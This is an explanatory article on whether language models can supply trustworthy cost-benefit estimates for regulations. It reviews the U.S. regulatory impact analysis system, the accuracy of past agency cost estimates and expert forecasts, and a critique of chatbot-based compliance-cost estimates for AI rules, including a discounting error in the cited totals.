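# Can language models produce trustworthy cost-benefit estimates for proposed policies?

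## What a cost-benefit estimate is made of

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging a proposed policy by adding up its expected gains and losses in money, relative to what would happen without it. Governments use it mainly before they adopt a regulation, when nobody can yet observe its effects, so much of the work is prediction. Economists call these predictions ex ante estimates. Ex post measurements, taken after the policy starts, show how accurate the predictions were.

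Analysts usually base their predictions on past studies, industry data and expert judgement. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are another source. Developers train them on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A user who asks one how much a rule would reduce workplace deaths will get a number within seconds. The importance of that number depends on which part of the estimate it is used for.

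### Who must produce an estimate, and why

According to the Mercatus Center's *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis*, President Gerald Ford first ordered economic analysis of major U.S. regulations in 1975, when many people suspected that regulation was adding to inflation. Agencies called the resulting documents "inflation impact statements". Ronald Reagan's 1981 order added a cost-benefit analysis and a review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office inside the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Bill Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept most of the system and remains in force.

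The current text, the White House's *Regulatory Planning and Review* (2025), requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of every "significant" regulatory action. For the largest ones, including rules likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, the agency must also submit its underlying analysis, quantify the effects where feasible, and do the same for reasonable alternatives. OIRA then has up to 90 days, in most cases, to review the draft and can send it back. An agency should adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that the benefits "justify its costs", which is a looser test than a simple numerical comparison. Among the alternatives, it should choose the one with the largest net benefit unless a statute requires something else. A February 2025 amendment extended these requirements to independent regulatory agencies, which OIRA had not previously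 reviewed. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy remains exempt.

A cost-benefit analysis is part of an impact assessment (American agencies say "regulatory impact analysis"), which also describes the problem and the options for solving it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), the analysis helps an agency decide whether to regulate at all and helps courts see whether the agency weighed the relevant factors.

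Circular A-4, OMB's guidance to agencies, explains how to do the calculation. OMB wrote it in 2003 and revised it heavily in November 2023. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of 31 January, directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. The same order told agencies to name ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to bring the total added cost of fiscal year 2025's rules well below zero. US agencies therefore use cost estimates both to weigh a rule against its benefits and to track their cost allowance.

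Other countries have similar duties. New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Act 2025 includes the principle that legislation should be expected to produce benefits greater than its costs. The accompanying guidance, the Ministry for Regulation's *Cost-benefit analysis* (2026), sets out six steps: define the situations with and without the change, identify the effects, put money values on them, discount them, account for uncertainty, and work out who gains and who loses. The ministry expects less analysis when the stakes are lower, and for a small change with little data, a table describing the effects in words may be enough.

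Agencies often describe the benefits or costs of large American rules in words instead of putting a money value on them. OMB's *Draft Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* covers fiscal year 2023, when agencies put money values on both benefits and costs for 19 rules, on only the costs for 10, and on only the benefits for one. One side of the comparison therefore had no money value in 11 of these 30 rules. The Regulatory Review cites a warning from the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner that agencies may be justifying some rules by unquantified benefits without knowing whether those exceed the known costs. These gaps are an obvious place to try a language model.

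### The parts

Every estimate starts from a **baseline**, the situation that would exist without the policy, which often differs from today's situation. The Ministry for Regulation gives the example of a law that would provide consumers with more information about a product when private firms are already working on their own solution. The baseline should then include the private solution, and the estimate should count only what the law adds.

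The next components are the number of people or firms affected and the **treatment effect**, the change in an outcome that the policy causes. Suppose injuries fall by 10% at plants that a rule covers and by 6% at similar plants that it does not cover. The rule then accounts for roughly 4 percentage points of the fall, and the other 6 would have happened anyway.

To add deaths, hours and dollars together, analysts need a money value for each unit of effect. The best-known is the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, rather than to prevent a particular person's certain death. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, gives the example of a survey of 100,000 people about a cut in risk that would mean one fewer death among them over a year. If they would pay $100 each on average, the group would pay $10 million, which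 is the value of one statistical life.

The cost side starts with compliance costs, the time and money that affected people and firms spend to follow the rule. A full estimate also includes the regulator's administrative costs and what the Ministry for Regulation calls distortionary costs, such as weaker competition or less innovation. Distortionary costs are hard to see and easy to leave out.

Taxes, subsidies and welfare payments are transfers, which move money from one group to another without using up resources. The payer's loss cancels the recipient's gain, so the payment drops out of the net benefit. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that OIRA's required analysis ignores the distributional and fiscal goals behind tax and transfer rules. If they are right, even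 a perfect forecast of the net benefit would not help an official much in deciding whether to adopt such a rule.

The last part is the **discount rate**. Costs often come early and benefits late, and a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years because its owner can invest it in the meantime. Analysts therefore shrink each future amount to its present value. For a policy whose effects run from year 0 to year T, the formula is:

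Net benefit = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over t = 0, 1, …, T

Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the yearly discount rate. At 3%, $100 of benefit ten years away counts as about $74 today, and at 7% it counts as about $51.

### A worked example

A hypothetical safety rule covers 50,000 workers, each of whom faces a 2 in 10,000 risk of dying on the job in a given year. Without the rule, about 10 die each year. An analyst predicts that the rule will cut the risk by 25%, which would avoid 2.5 deaths a year. At an illustrative $13 million per death avoided, the benefit is $32.5 million a year. Firms spend $24 million a year to comply, so the net benefit is $8.5 million a year.

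If the cut is 15% and nothing else changes, the rule avoids 1.5 deaths, the benefit falls to $19.5 million, and the rule loses $4.5 million a year. The rule breaks even at a cut of about 18.5%, so an analyst who is unsure whether the true figure is 15% or 25% does not know whether the rule is worth having.

Analysts test for this kind of fragility by varying one assumption at a time, and then several at once. The rule still gains $2 million if the cut is 20%, and $6.1 million if the cut is 25% but costs run 10% over the forecast. If the cut is 20% and costs run 10% over, the rule loses $0.4 million. OMB gives a related warning about its totals for fiscal year 2023, which in 2022 dollars were $49–78 billion in annual benefits and $15–19 billion in annual costs. The low ends of the two ranges need not occur together, so the net benefit could be anywhere from $30 billion to $63 billion.

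The discount rate matters when costs and benefits arrive at different times. Suppose instead that firms pay $250 million at the start for equipment that lasts ten years and delivers the same $32.5 million of benefit at the end of each year. Over its life, the rule has a net benefit of about $27 million at a 3% discount rate and a net loss of about $22 million at 7%.

### Which numbers a model could supply

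| Part | In the example | Usual source | Room for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 deaths per 10,000 workers a year | Official statistics and a forecast of the trend | Some, for the trend |
| People affected | 50,000 workers | Labour statistics | Little, where good statistics exist |
| Treatment effect | 25% cut in risk | Trials, studies of similar rules, expert judgement | Large |
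| Value per unit | $13 million per death avoided | Official guidance | None |
| Compliance cost | $24 million a year | Industry data, engineering estimates | Large for hours and prices |
| Discount rate | 3% or 7% | Official guidance | None |

Officials have already chosen the numbers for two of the rows, so a model has nothing to estimate there. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) lists the US health department's central value of a statistical life as $14.1 million and its value of an hour of unpaid time as $20.27. Replacing the illustrative $13 million with $14.1 million lowers the break-even cut from 18.5% to about 17%, so the rule's costs still exceed its benefits if the true cut is 15%.

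Officials choose these numbers and sometimes reverse their choices. The Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance on the value of a statistical life in April 2024. Less than two years later the CPSC (2026) withdrew it, citing weak supporting evidence, a poor match with other federal guidance and the appearance of inflating benefits. Discount rates have changed too. OMB lowered its default from 10% to 7% in 1992, and the 2003 Circular A-4 calls for results at both 3% and 7%. The 2023 revision set a default of 2.0% (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). At 2% the ten-year equipment rule above would gain about $42 million. Cordes (2026), whom OMB asked to be one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still favours a revision, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

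The Mercatus Center distinguishes statements of fact, such as how many deaths a rule could prevent, from value judgements, such as how much weight future people's welfare should get. Elected governments and their appointees are responsible for the value judgements, so a model that used its own discount rate without saying so would be making policy, even if the rate were sensible. Factual questions have right answers that may eventually be measured, so a model can be tested on them. The treatment effect is the most important factual input because it is often both the least certain number in the estimate and the one that determines the result. Compliance cost is nearly as important.

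### Terms for testing a prediction

To compare effects on very different outcomes, such as test scores and earnings, researchers who test predictions usually divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, a measure of how widely individuals differ. If pupils' scores have an SD of 15 points and a tutoring programme raises the average by 3 points, the treatment effect is 0.2 SD. When a study finds no statistically significant effect, researchers call the result a null effect. The policy may still have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

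A good forecaster also says how sure a forecast is, often with a range, such as "an 80% chance that the cut lies between 10% and 30%". Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside such ranges. If only 50 of a forecaster's hundred 80% ranges contain the true value, coverage is 50% and the forecaster is badly overconfident. Calibration is the agreement between stated and actual uncertainty, so a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges contain the true value about 80% of the time. Very wide ranges can achieve this while giving a decision-maker almost no information, so coverage needs to be judged together with the width of the ranges.

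A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a 2025 cutoff would lack the health department's values for 2026 unless a user supplied them or the model could search for them. Leakage occurs when the training data contain the results that a researcher asks the model to predict. If a model was trained on a 2019 journal article reporting a trial's findings, asking it to "predict" those findings may measure memory. A regulator's new rule has no published results, so a score that rests on leakage will overstate how well the model does on the real task. Researchers guard against leakage by using results that were published after the cutoff or not published at all. A validation sample is a set of cases with measured outcomes, used to find out how large a model's errors are.

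### What "trustworthy" means

An estimate is trustworthy if it is accurate enough for the decision, honest about its uncertainty, free of one-sided error and open to checking.

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on how close the rule is to break-even. In the safety example, predicting a 25% cut when the true cut is 15% makes a net loss look like a net gain. If compliance cost only $5 million a year, the same error wouldn't change the conclusion, because any cut above about 4% would pay for the rule. So no single error rate can qualify a model for all regulatory work.

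Stating uncertainty honestly matters most when the decision is close. An official who would approve a safety rule after seeing "25%" may instead pay for a trial first, or choose a cheaper version of the rule, if the estimate is "25%, but quite possibly 15%".

Consistent bias does more harm than random error of the same size. Random errors across fifty rules partly cancel, but a steady tendency to overstate benefits, or to favour one political side's policies, pushes all fifty decisions the same way. Bias can also be hard to notice in a single estimate, because the number may look reasonable by itself.

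The last condition is that readers can see how the number was derived. According to the Ministry for Regulation, one merit of cost-benefit analysis is that its assumptions can be tested independently. If an analyst takes a 25% reduction from a published trial, a critic can object that the trial covered a different industry. If a chatbot gives the same figure without a source, the critic has nothing to examine, even if the figure is correct. Official estimates do not always meet these four conditions either, and OMB cautions that advance estimates of both costs and benefits may be too high or too low. The fair standard for a model is therefore the record of past official estimates.

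## How accurate official estimates and expert forecasts have been

### Official estimates checked against results

Economists check official estimates by comparing an agency's advance estimate for a rule with a later study of the same rule. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) did this in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* for the direct costs of 28 environmental and workplace-safety rules. The agencies had overestimated total costs for 14 of the rules and underestimated them for 3.

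The 1999 working-paper version covers 25 rules and gives more detail. In it, Harrington and colleagues call an estimate accurate if the later cost fell within the agency's own error range, or within 25% of a single figure in either direction. They judged three predictions for each rule:

| Prediction | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Could not be determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
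| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Agencies therefore estimated total cost accurately for 5 of the 19 rules that the economists could judge, or about a quarter. The 25% margin for accuracy is generous. In the safety example from the previous section, the analyst expected $32.5 million of benefits and $24 million of costs a year. If benefits were 25% lower and costs 25% higher, both forecasts would still count as accurate, but the rule would lose $5.6 million a year instead of gaining $8.5 million.

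The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did not consistently overestimate or underestimate unit costs. The EPA overestimated them for three rules, underestimated them for four and got four right. Both agencies still tended to overestimate total costs, because they overestimated how much pollution or exposure their rules would remove. One reason was poor compliance. Firms spent far less on OSHA's 1976 coke oven standard than the agency had forecast, mainly because many did not fully comply.

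A cost below the forecast is therefore not always good news. Suppose a fifth of the firms in the safety example ignore the rule. Costs fall to $19.2 million, so the original estimate of $24 million looks 25% too high. But benefits also fall, to $26 million, and the net benefit shrinks from $8.5 million to $6.8 million.

Agencies also got baselines wrong. Analysts of the 1990 limits on sulphur dioxide did not foresee that railway deregulation and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway. Legal Planet (2022), an environmental-law blog, similarly concludes from the EPA's reappraisal of its mercury rule that some of a rule's expected benefits may arrive without it in a sector as unpredictable as energy.

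Analysts also underestimated innovation. They expected scrubbers, which strip sulphur dioxide from power-plant exhaust, to remove 80–85% of the gas, but scrubbers typically removed about 95%. They assumed power plants could burn mixtures with only 5% low-sulphur coal, but plants learned to burn mixtures with up to 40%. Before regulators set a limit for hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, they estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers made simple changes and destroyed only three.

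Several practices push regulators' cost estimates upward. Regulators often have to show that firms can meet a rule with known methods, so they rarely count on inventions. They deliberately set some estimates closer to a maximum than to an average. Agencies also tend to soften rules between the proposal and the final version, and Harrington and colleagues suspect that the final cost estimates often miss those late changes. The effect was strongest for rules that use permits or fees instead of fixed requirements, where agencies overestimated costs in seven of eight cases.

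Agencies' estimates of total costs improved after the White House expanded its oversight in 1981, but their unit-cost estimates did not. Agencies had overestimated total costs for all five federal rules in the sample that predate 1981. For the later rules that the economists could judge, five estimates were too high, two were too low and four were accurate.

OMB's 2005 validation review covered 47 rules and used the same 25% margin. It concluded that agencies tend to overestimate both benefits and costs, but benefits more often. Resources for the Future, the research institute where Harrington and Nelson worked, later ran a project with 34 retrospective reviews. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the project found that agencies had overestimated benefits by 25% or more for 10 of 22 rules or requirements, had been relatively accurate for 6 and had underestimated benefits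 for 6. The EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants had exaggerated benefit estimates more often than rules in any other area.

When an agency overestimates both the costs and the benefits of a rule, the errors partly cancel in the net benefit, so the agency can still reach the right decision. But this cancellation is unreliable, because a new technology can cut the cost of a rule without changing its benefits.

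### Why almost nobody checks

Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts and found only 25 rules with both an agency forecast and a detailed later study. Several experts recommended rules they believed someone had already checked, but the team could not find detailed information from after those rules took effect.

In most cases no law requires an agency to review a policy's effects after adopting it. A review takes limited staff and money, and it may embarrass the agency that pays for it. Independent researchers have therefore done most of the detailed studies. In 1990, however, Congress ordered the EPA to assess the benefits and costs of the first twenty years of the Clean Air Act.

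Checking estimates is also difficult. After a rule takes effect, analysts can observe what firms spent, but they still have to guess what firms would have spent without the rule. An estimate can also be right by one measure and wrong by another. Harrington and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. There turn out to be 200 plants, each of which spends $100,000 and was polluting half as much as the agency thought. The agency's total is exactly right, but it overestimated the cost per plant and underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed, which is $4,000 instead of the predicted $2,666.

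The rules that get checked are not typical. Eight of the 25 used market-based incentives, which account for a tiny fraction of all regulation. Harrington's team says such rules are probably overrepresented because ex post information on them is easier to obtain and because economists, who do most of the checking, take a special interest in them. Scoring a language model on these cases would therefore test it on an unusual group of rules.

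### The dispute over direction

Industry groups have long argued that agencies understate the costs of their rules, while environmental groups have argued that agencies overstate them. The White House recently backed the industry groups' view in *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President. The chapter starts from the $1.8 trillion in lifetime costs that agencies reported for the Biden administration's rules, then relies on a 2024 analysis by the economist Casey Mulligan. He argues that agencies often count only clerical burdens, such as hours of paperwork, and neglect the resources firms use up and the opportunities people lose.

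Mulligan estimated that the four regulators overseeing health, communications, consumer finance and labour left out $16 of cost for every $1 they reported. The other agencies reported about 59% of the costs Mulligan expected. Mulligan therefore projected a true cost of about $5.8 trillion. Agencies' reported costs were later 13.3% below the projection, so the White House cut the total by the same percentage, to $5.02 trillion.

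That adjustment assumes that missing costs rise and fall in proportion to reported ones. More importantly, the $5.02 trillion is a projection. Nobody measured these costs after the rules took effect, so the figure cannot show, as an ex post study can, that agencies' estimates were wrong. The White House chapter also converts regulatory costs into lost economic growth by assuming that every dollar of cost is pure waste and that the rules produce no market benefits, an assumption it describes as "surely violated in practice".

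Mulligan's reasoning about omitted costs still holds in principle, because the retrospective studies compare estimated direct costs with actual ones and so cannot detect a category that both leave out. Harrington and colleagues list several such categories, including disrupted production, diverted management attention and discouraged investment. They also describe a study of five hazardous-waste rules, in which the EPA's cost estimates for three of the rules left out waste such as batteries and fluorescent lamps. Later exempting this waste saved an estimated $200 million, which suggests how much the original estimates had missed.

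The size of the omission is much less certain. Economy-wide models cited by Harrington's team put the long-run social costs of regulation 30–50% above direct compliance spending, but nobody had tested such models against real outcomes. Estimates from firms' accounts varied widely. One study of the steel industry found that a dollar of reported pollution-control spending could be associated with as much as $12 of total cost, while a study of 11 industries put the figure at 80 cents because savings elsewhere in production more than offset the hidden costs. Mulligan's ratio of 16 missing dollars to one reported dollar is far above most of these figures, although it covers different rules and mostly different agencies.

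Even paperwork estimates, which should be the easiest to produce, have gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 of them in a 2018 review. Of these, 76 gave no dollar cost, and one estimate understated the cost by as much as $270 million.

Other critics object that officials leave out benefits. Milford's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* describes a January 2026 EPA rule on emissions from combustion turbines. The EPA estimated what the rule would cost industry but listed the health effects of the pollution without putting a money value on them. The agency argued that its earlier methods had given the public "a false sense of precision".

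Milford, a scientist who has worked on these analyses for more than 30 years, replies that the EPA already had a way of showing uncertainty. For its 2024 proposal on the same turbines, the agency reported a low and a high benefit, using estimates of the risk of death from two large studies, one of 1.6 million adults and one of 68.5 million older Americans on Medicare. Milford also argues that the older method was cautious. It excluded reproductive and metabolic effects that had only suggestive evidence, and it valued an illness mainly by the cost of treatment and lost days of work or school, which leaves out pain and suffering.

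The EPA has some reason to be cautious about putting a money value on benefits, since later reviews found that its air toxics rules often exaggerated them. But a benefit with no money value counts as zero in the total, which is a worse estimate than a wide range. Policy choices also affect the benefits that agencies do count. Under some past administrations, the EPA assumed no gain from cutting fine-particle pollution below 10 micrograms per cubic metre, while under President Biden it assumed gains at any level. Someone who asks a language model to estimate the benefits of a clean-air rule needs to know which assumption the model used.

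The three complaints are compatible, because the same document can overestimate what firms will spend on equipment and omit both wider costs and some benefits. The evidence on direct compliance costs is the strongest because it comes from measurements after the fact, and it shows overestimates more often than underestimates. There is much less evidence against which to check a model's estimates of the omitted costs and benefits.

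### How well experts forecast study results

When no study of a policy exists, agencies often turn to expert judgement. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025, revised April 2026) is the largest test of such judgement in the social sciences. It covers all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite people to predict its results before they are known. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people.

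Results were available for 66 of the 100 projects. About 34,000 of the forecasts concern those 66, according to *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a survey that asked people to predict how accurate the platform's forecasters had been. The researchers who ran each study chose its key questions, which total 1,482 across the 100 projects (Vivalt, 2025).

Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite predictive of which treatments would work better. Forecasts that are all somewhat too high can therefore help an official choose among five job-training programmes, but they may lead an official who is deciding whether to fund a single programme to approve one that costs more than it is worth.

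The proposed remedy is to shrink the forecasts towards a more realistic benchmark and to give more weight to people who have been accurate before. If experts predict a gain of 0.3 SD in a field where similar programmes usually produce 0.1 SD, a shrunken forecast would lie somewhere in between. The size of the adjustment depends on how much past forecasters overshot, so the correction requires a record of forecasts and results.

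Academics forecast more accurately than non-academics, but expertise in the field of the study did not improve accuracy. A paid panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than other users, though not all repeat forecasters did. People who were accurate on some studies tended to be accurate on others, which allowed DellaVigna and Vivalt to identify a group of "superforecasters".

Vivalt found that people who said they were more confident were less accurate, and attributes this to a set of overconfident forecasters whom the platform could track over time. Most earlier research had suggested the opposite. DellaVigna and Pope, for example, found that confidence predicted accuracy to some extent, especially among non-experts. They also found that experts as a group beat non-experts, except at ranking treatments from best to worst. So an agency cannot safely assume that its most confident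 adviser is its most accurate, and would learn more from advisers' past forecasts.

These people were predicting the results of research studies, many of them experiments with a clear treatment and a measured outcome. A regulation usually applies to a whole industry for years, and firms may respond to it in ways that no study has examined. Expert forecasts of a regulation's effects could well be less accurate.

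An agency can also assume, without consulting experts, that a policy will do what similar policies did elsewhere. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, measured the accuracy of this method as a benchmark for language models' forecasts of trials. Using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, such as cash transfers, Vivalt predicted each study's result from the other studies of the same programme and outcome. The median error was 0.093 SD, and the mean error was 0.170 SD because a minority of predictions were far off. On a test with an SD of 15 points, the median error is about 1.4 points, nearly half the 3-point gain from the tutoring programme in the earlier example.

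## Compliance costs of three AI rules, estimated by chatbots

A language model could plausibly estimate compliance costs, because much of the estimate depends on guessing how long tasks will take. Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, tried this on three proposed rules about AI and personal data in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* Rinehart told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers, the employees who make sure that a company follows the law, and to estimate how many hours their imaginary companies would need to comply in the first year and in each later year. Rinehart concluded that the official figures were systematically too low.

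### The official figures

Two of the rules implement California's Consumer Privacy Act. The risk-assessment rule requires a business that sells personal information, or uses it in other risky ways, to write down the benefits and the privacy risks of doing so. The automated-decision rule covers software that makes significant decisions about people, such as on jobs or loans. Businesses must tell people about the software and let them opt out. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules, estimates what both would cost.

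After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that each firm would spend 120 hours on risk assessments in the first year. They averaged the hourly pay of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40, so the cost per firm is 120 × $56.40 = $6,768. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the Act would have to write an assessment, so they averaged the total costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of them, which gave $207 million. For later years they assumed 15–30% of the first-year cost, or $31–62 million a year.

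The estimate for the automated-decision rule had less evidence to support it. The economists assumed that a software developer would work on the changes for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, or 240–360 hours in total. At $91.14 an hour, each firm would spend $21,874–32,810, and all firms together would spend $835 million in the first year.

These hours cover only the work that the rules add. Behnke and colleagues acknowledge that a complete risk assessment usually takes several employees months of work. They argue that existing law already requires firms to consider harm to consumers, so most of that work belongs in the baseline and only the organising and record-keeping count as a cost of the new rule.

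The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed the federal rule in September 2024. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would require companies to report every quarter if they trained AI models, or bought computing clusters, above certain sizes. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to its entry in AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies. The bureau expected "between zero and 15 companies" to file reports, taking 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours, so the benchmark depends heavily on how many companies report.

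### The chatbots' answers

| Hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | Claude 450–640, Grok 480–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

The first-year figures do not support Rinehart's claim that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs". ChatGPT's federal estimate is 16% below the official one. Its range for the automated-decision rule is lower than the official range at both ends, and its range for risk assessments includes the official figure. Grok's federal estimate is only 14% above the official one. By the 25% margin that Harrington and colleagues used for past rules, ChatGPT's and Grok's federal estimates agree with the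 bureau's, but Claude's does not.

Rinehart gave a milder summary in September 2025. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* described the models as "usually close to first year estimates" but much higher on yearly costs after that. This fits ChatGPT's answers well, but not Claude's and Grok's first-year hours for risk assessments, which were three to five times the official figure.

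The claim is strongest for the later years, when all three models exceeded the official figures for both California rules. The official figures are also weakest for those years, because Behnke and colleagues had no reliable way to estimate how many firms would change their use of personal information and so applied the same 15–30% to both rules. For risk assessments, Claude and Grok put the later years at roughly 40% of the first. Either share could be right, and the gap is a good reason for an official to ask firms about it.

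### Why the models might agree and still be wrong

The chatbots may have answered a different question from the economists. Rinehart asked how many hours a company would need to comply, and a compliance officer could reasonably count the whole risk assessment. The official estimate of 120 hours excludes work that existing law already requires. If the full job takes 500 hours and firms would have done 380 of them anyway, both figures are correct, but only the 120 hours belong in a cost-benefit analysis. To test the official estimate, a user would have to tell the model what existing law already requires and ask only for the additional hours.

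The compliance officer role may also have raised the estimates. Compliance officers look for obligations, and much of what they and their consultants write is about how much work a new law creates, so a model imitating them could reproduce that emphasis. Rinehart's March test included no other role, such as an agency economist, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Agreement between the models does little to rule out these problems. Averaging several estimates reduces error only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The error of the average of n models then has a standard deviation of:

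s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If three models' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of their average is 0.58s, where s is the standard deviation for one model. With ρ = 0.8 it is 0.93s, so the second and third models add little. A high correlation is plausible because developers train their models on much of the same public text, and all three models got the same role and question. Averaging more models does not reduce a bias they all share.

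Rinehart could not measure the correlation or the bias, because none of the rules had taken effect and nobody knew the true hours. The test was inspired by a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,052 real people from interviews and then compared the simulations with the people. Rinehart's companies had no real counterparts, so that comparison was impossible. Rinehart accepted much of this, calling all of the estimates "heroic" and the chatbots' answers a "gut check".

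There are better arguments that the official figures are too low. Behnke and colleagues counted one risk assessment per firm, although some firms will need several. They also assumed that employees would do the work, but small firms may hire consultants instead. Rinehart found that cybersecurity consultants typically charge $148 an hour, which would raise the cost per firm from $6,768 to $17,760. According to a critique on the California Chamber of Commerce's website (CalChamber 2024), the official costs also leave out the effects of how consumers and businesses respond to the rules.

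Three trade associations told the federal bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of Pundi X, a payments company, suggested that the reports could cost a company $570,000–815,500 a year. Even at $100 an hour, the lower figure would pay for 5,700 hours, more than the bureau expected from all the companies combined. These critics have an interest in high estimates, but they at least state assumptions that others can check. If the models' training data included such complaints, the models' high estimates would partly reflect them.

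### The ten-year totals

Rinehart also converted the hours into ten-year costs at a 2% discount rate, and calculated from the official figures that risk assessments would cost $4.4–7 billion. That estimate cannot be right, because firms would spend $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine. Those amounts add up to about $764 million, and discounting would lower the total.

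If firms pay at the start of each year, the first year's cost needs no discounting. A dollar a year for the next nine years is worth 1/1.02 + 1/1.02² + … + 1/1.02⁹ = 8.16 dollars today. The ten-year cost is therefore:

- Low: $207 million + 8.16 × $31 million ≈ $0.46 billion
- High: $207 million + 8.16 × $62 million ≈ $0.71 billion

A single mistake would explain the difference. Adding up the ten years without discounting gives $485 million at the low end and $764 million at the high end. Multiplying these by 9.16 gives $4.4 billion and $7.0 billion, exactly Rinehart's totals. The number 9.16 is the present value of a dollar paid at the start of each of ten years. Rinehart therefore seems to have added up ten years of costs and then treated the sum as if firms paid it every year. This fits Rinehart's description of the method as "summing them all up and then discounting them back to present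 value". The same calculation reproduces the other totals for risk assessments:

| Risk assessments, ten-year cost | Rinehart's total | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Official hours, average of the three scenarios | $4.4–7.0 billion | $0.46–0.71 billion |
| Official hours, all 52,326 businesses | $7.6–12.0 billion | $0.79–1.2 billion |
| Claude's and Grok's hours, all 52,326 businesses | $47.3–74.1 billion | $4.8–7.5 billion |

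It also reproduces Rinehart's upper figure of $28.3 billion for the automated-decision rule, which should be about $2.9 billion.

The mistake inflates every row by nearly the same factor, so it barely affects the comparison between the chatbots and the officials. Rinehart's statement that Claude's and Grok's cost estimates were ten times higher has a separate flaw, because it compares a total for all 52,326 businesses with an official total for an average of about 30,500 businesses. For the same number of businesses, the chatbots' estimates are about six times the official ones.

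This mistake may not have come from a chatbot, and it is larger than the difference between any two chatbots' estimates of hours. An agency that checked only the model's answers would have missed it.

### Two later bills

The September article used a similar method on AB 1018, a California bill on automated decision systems, and added Google's Gemini as a fourth model. Estimates of the ten-year cost to one company ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13.4-fold difference. Part of the difference arises because Gemini's low figure is for a firm that uses such a system, while Claude's high figure is for a firm that develops one.

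The mistake in the March totals probably recurs here. Claude's highest first-year cost for a developer was $132,000. To reach a ten-year cost of $8.3 million, the developer would have to spend an average of more than $900,000 a year over the next nine years. Claude expected annual costs to nearly double once audits began in 2030, but that increase is far too small to produce such a total. The same correction as before would reduce the $8.3 million to roughly $0.8 million. Rinehart's economy-wide totals, some in the trillions of dollars, would shrink in proportion.

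The models' other inputs also differed. Gemini used $150–250 an hour for a mix of technical and legal staff, while Claude used about $85–110. Grok's mix of staff and pay works out at $79.50 an hour, but it used $70 and $65 in its cost calculation. When Rinehart asked which kinds of business the bill would cover, Claude listed 92 and Gemini 19. Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the total more uncertain than any one of them, so a range of hours alone would understate how much the models differed.

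In June 2025, Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used chatbots to estimate the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for developers of the largest AI models. The estimates ran from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the law's effects would be unpredictable, but it could just as well be a sign that chatbots are poor at this task. In March, Rinehart had treated agreement between the models as evidence that officials underestimate costs. Both agreement and disagreement therefore counted against a regulation, whereas a test needs some possible result that would count in the regulation's favor.

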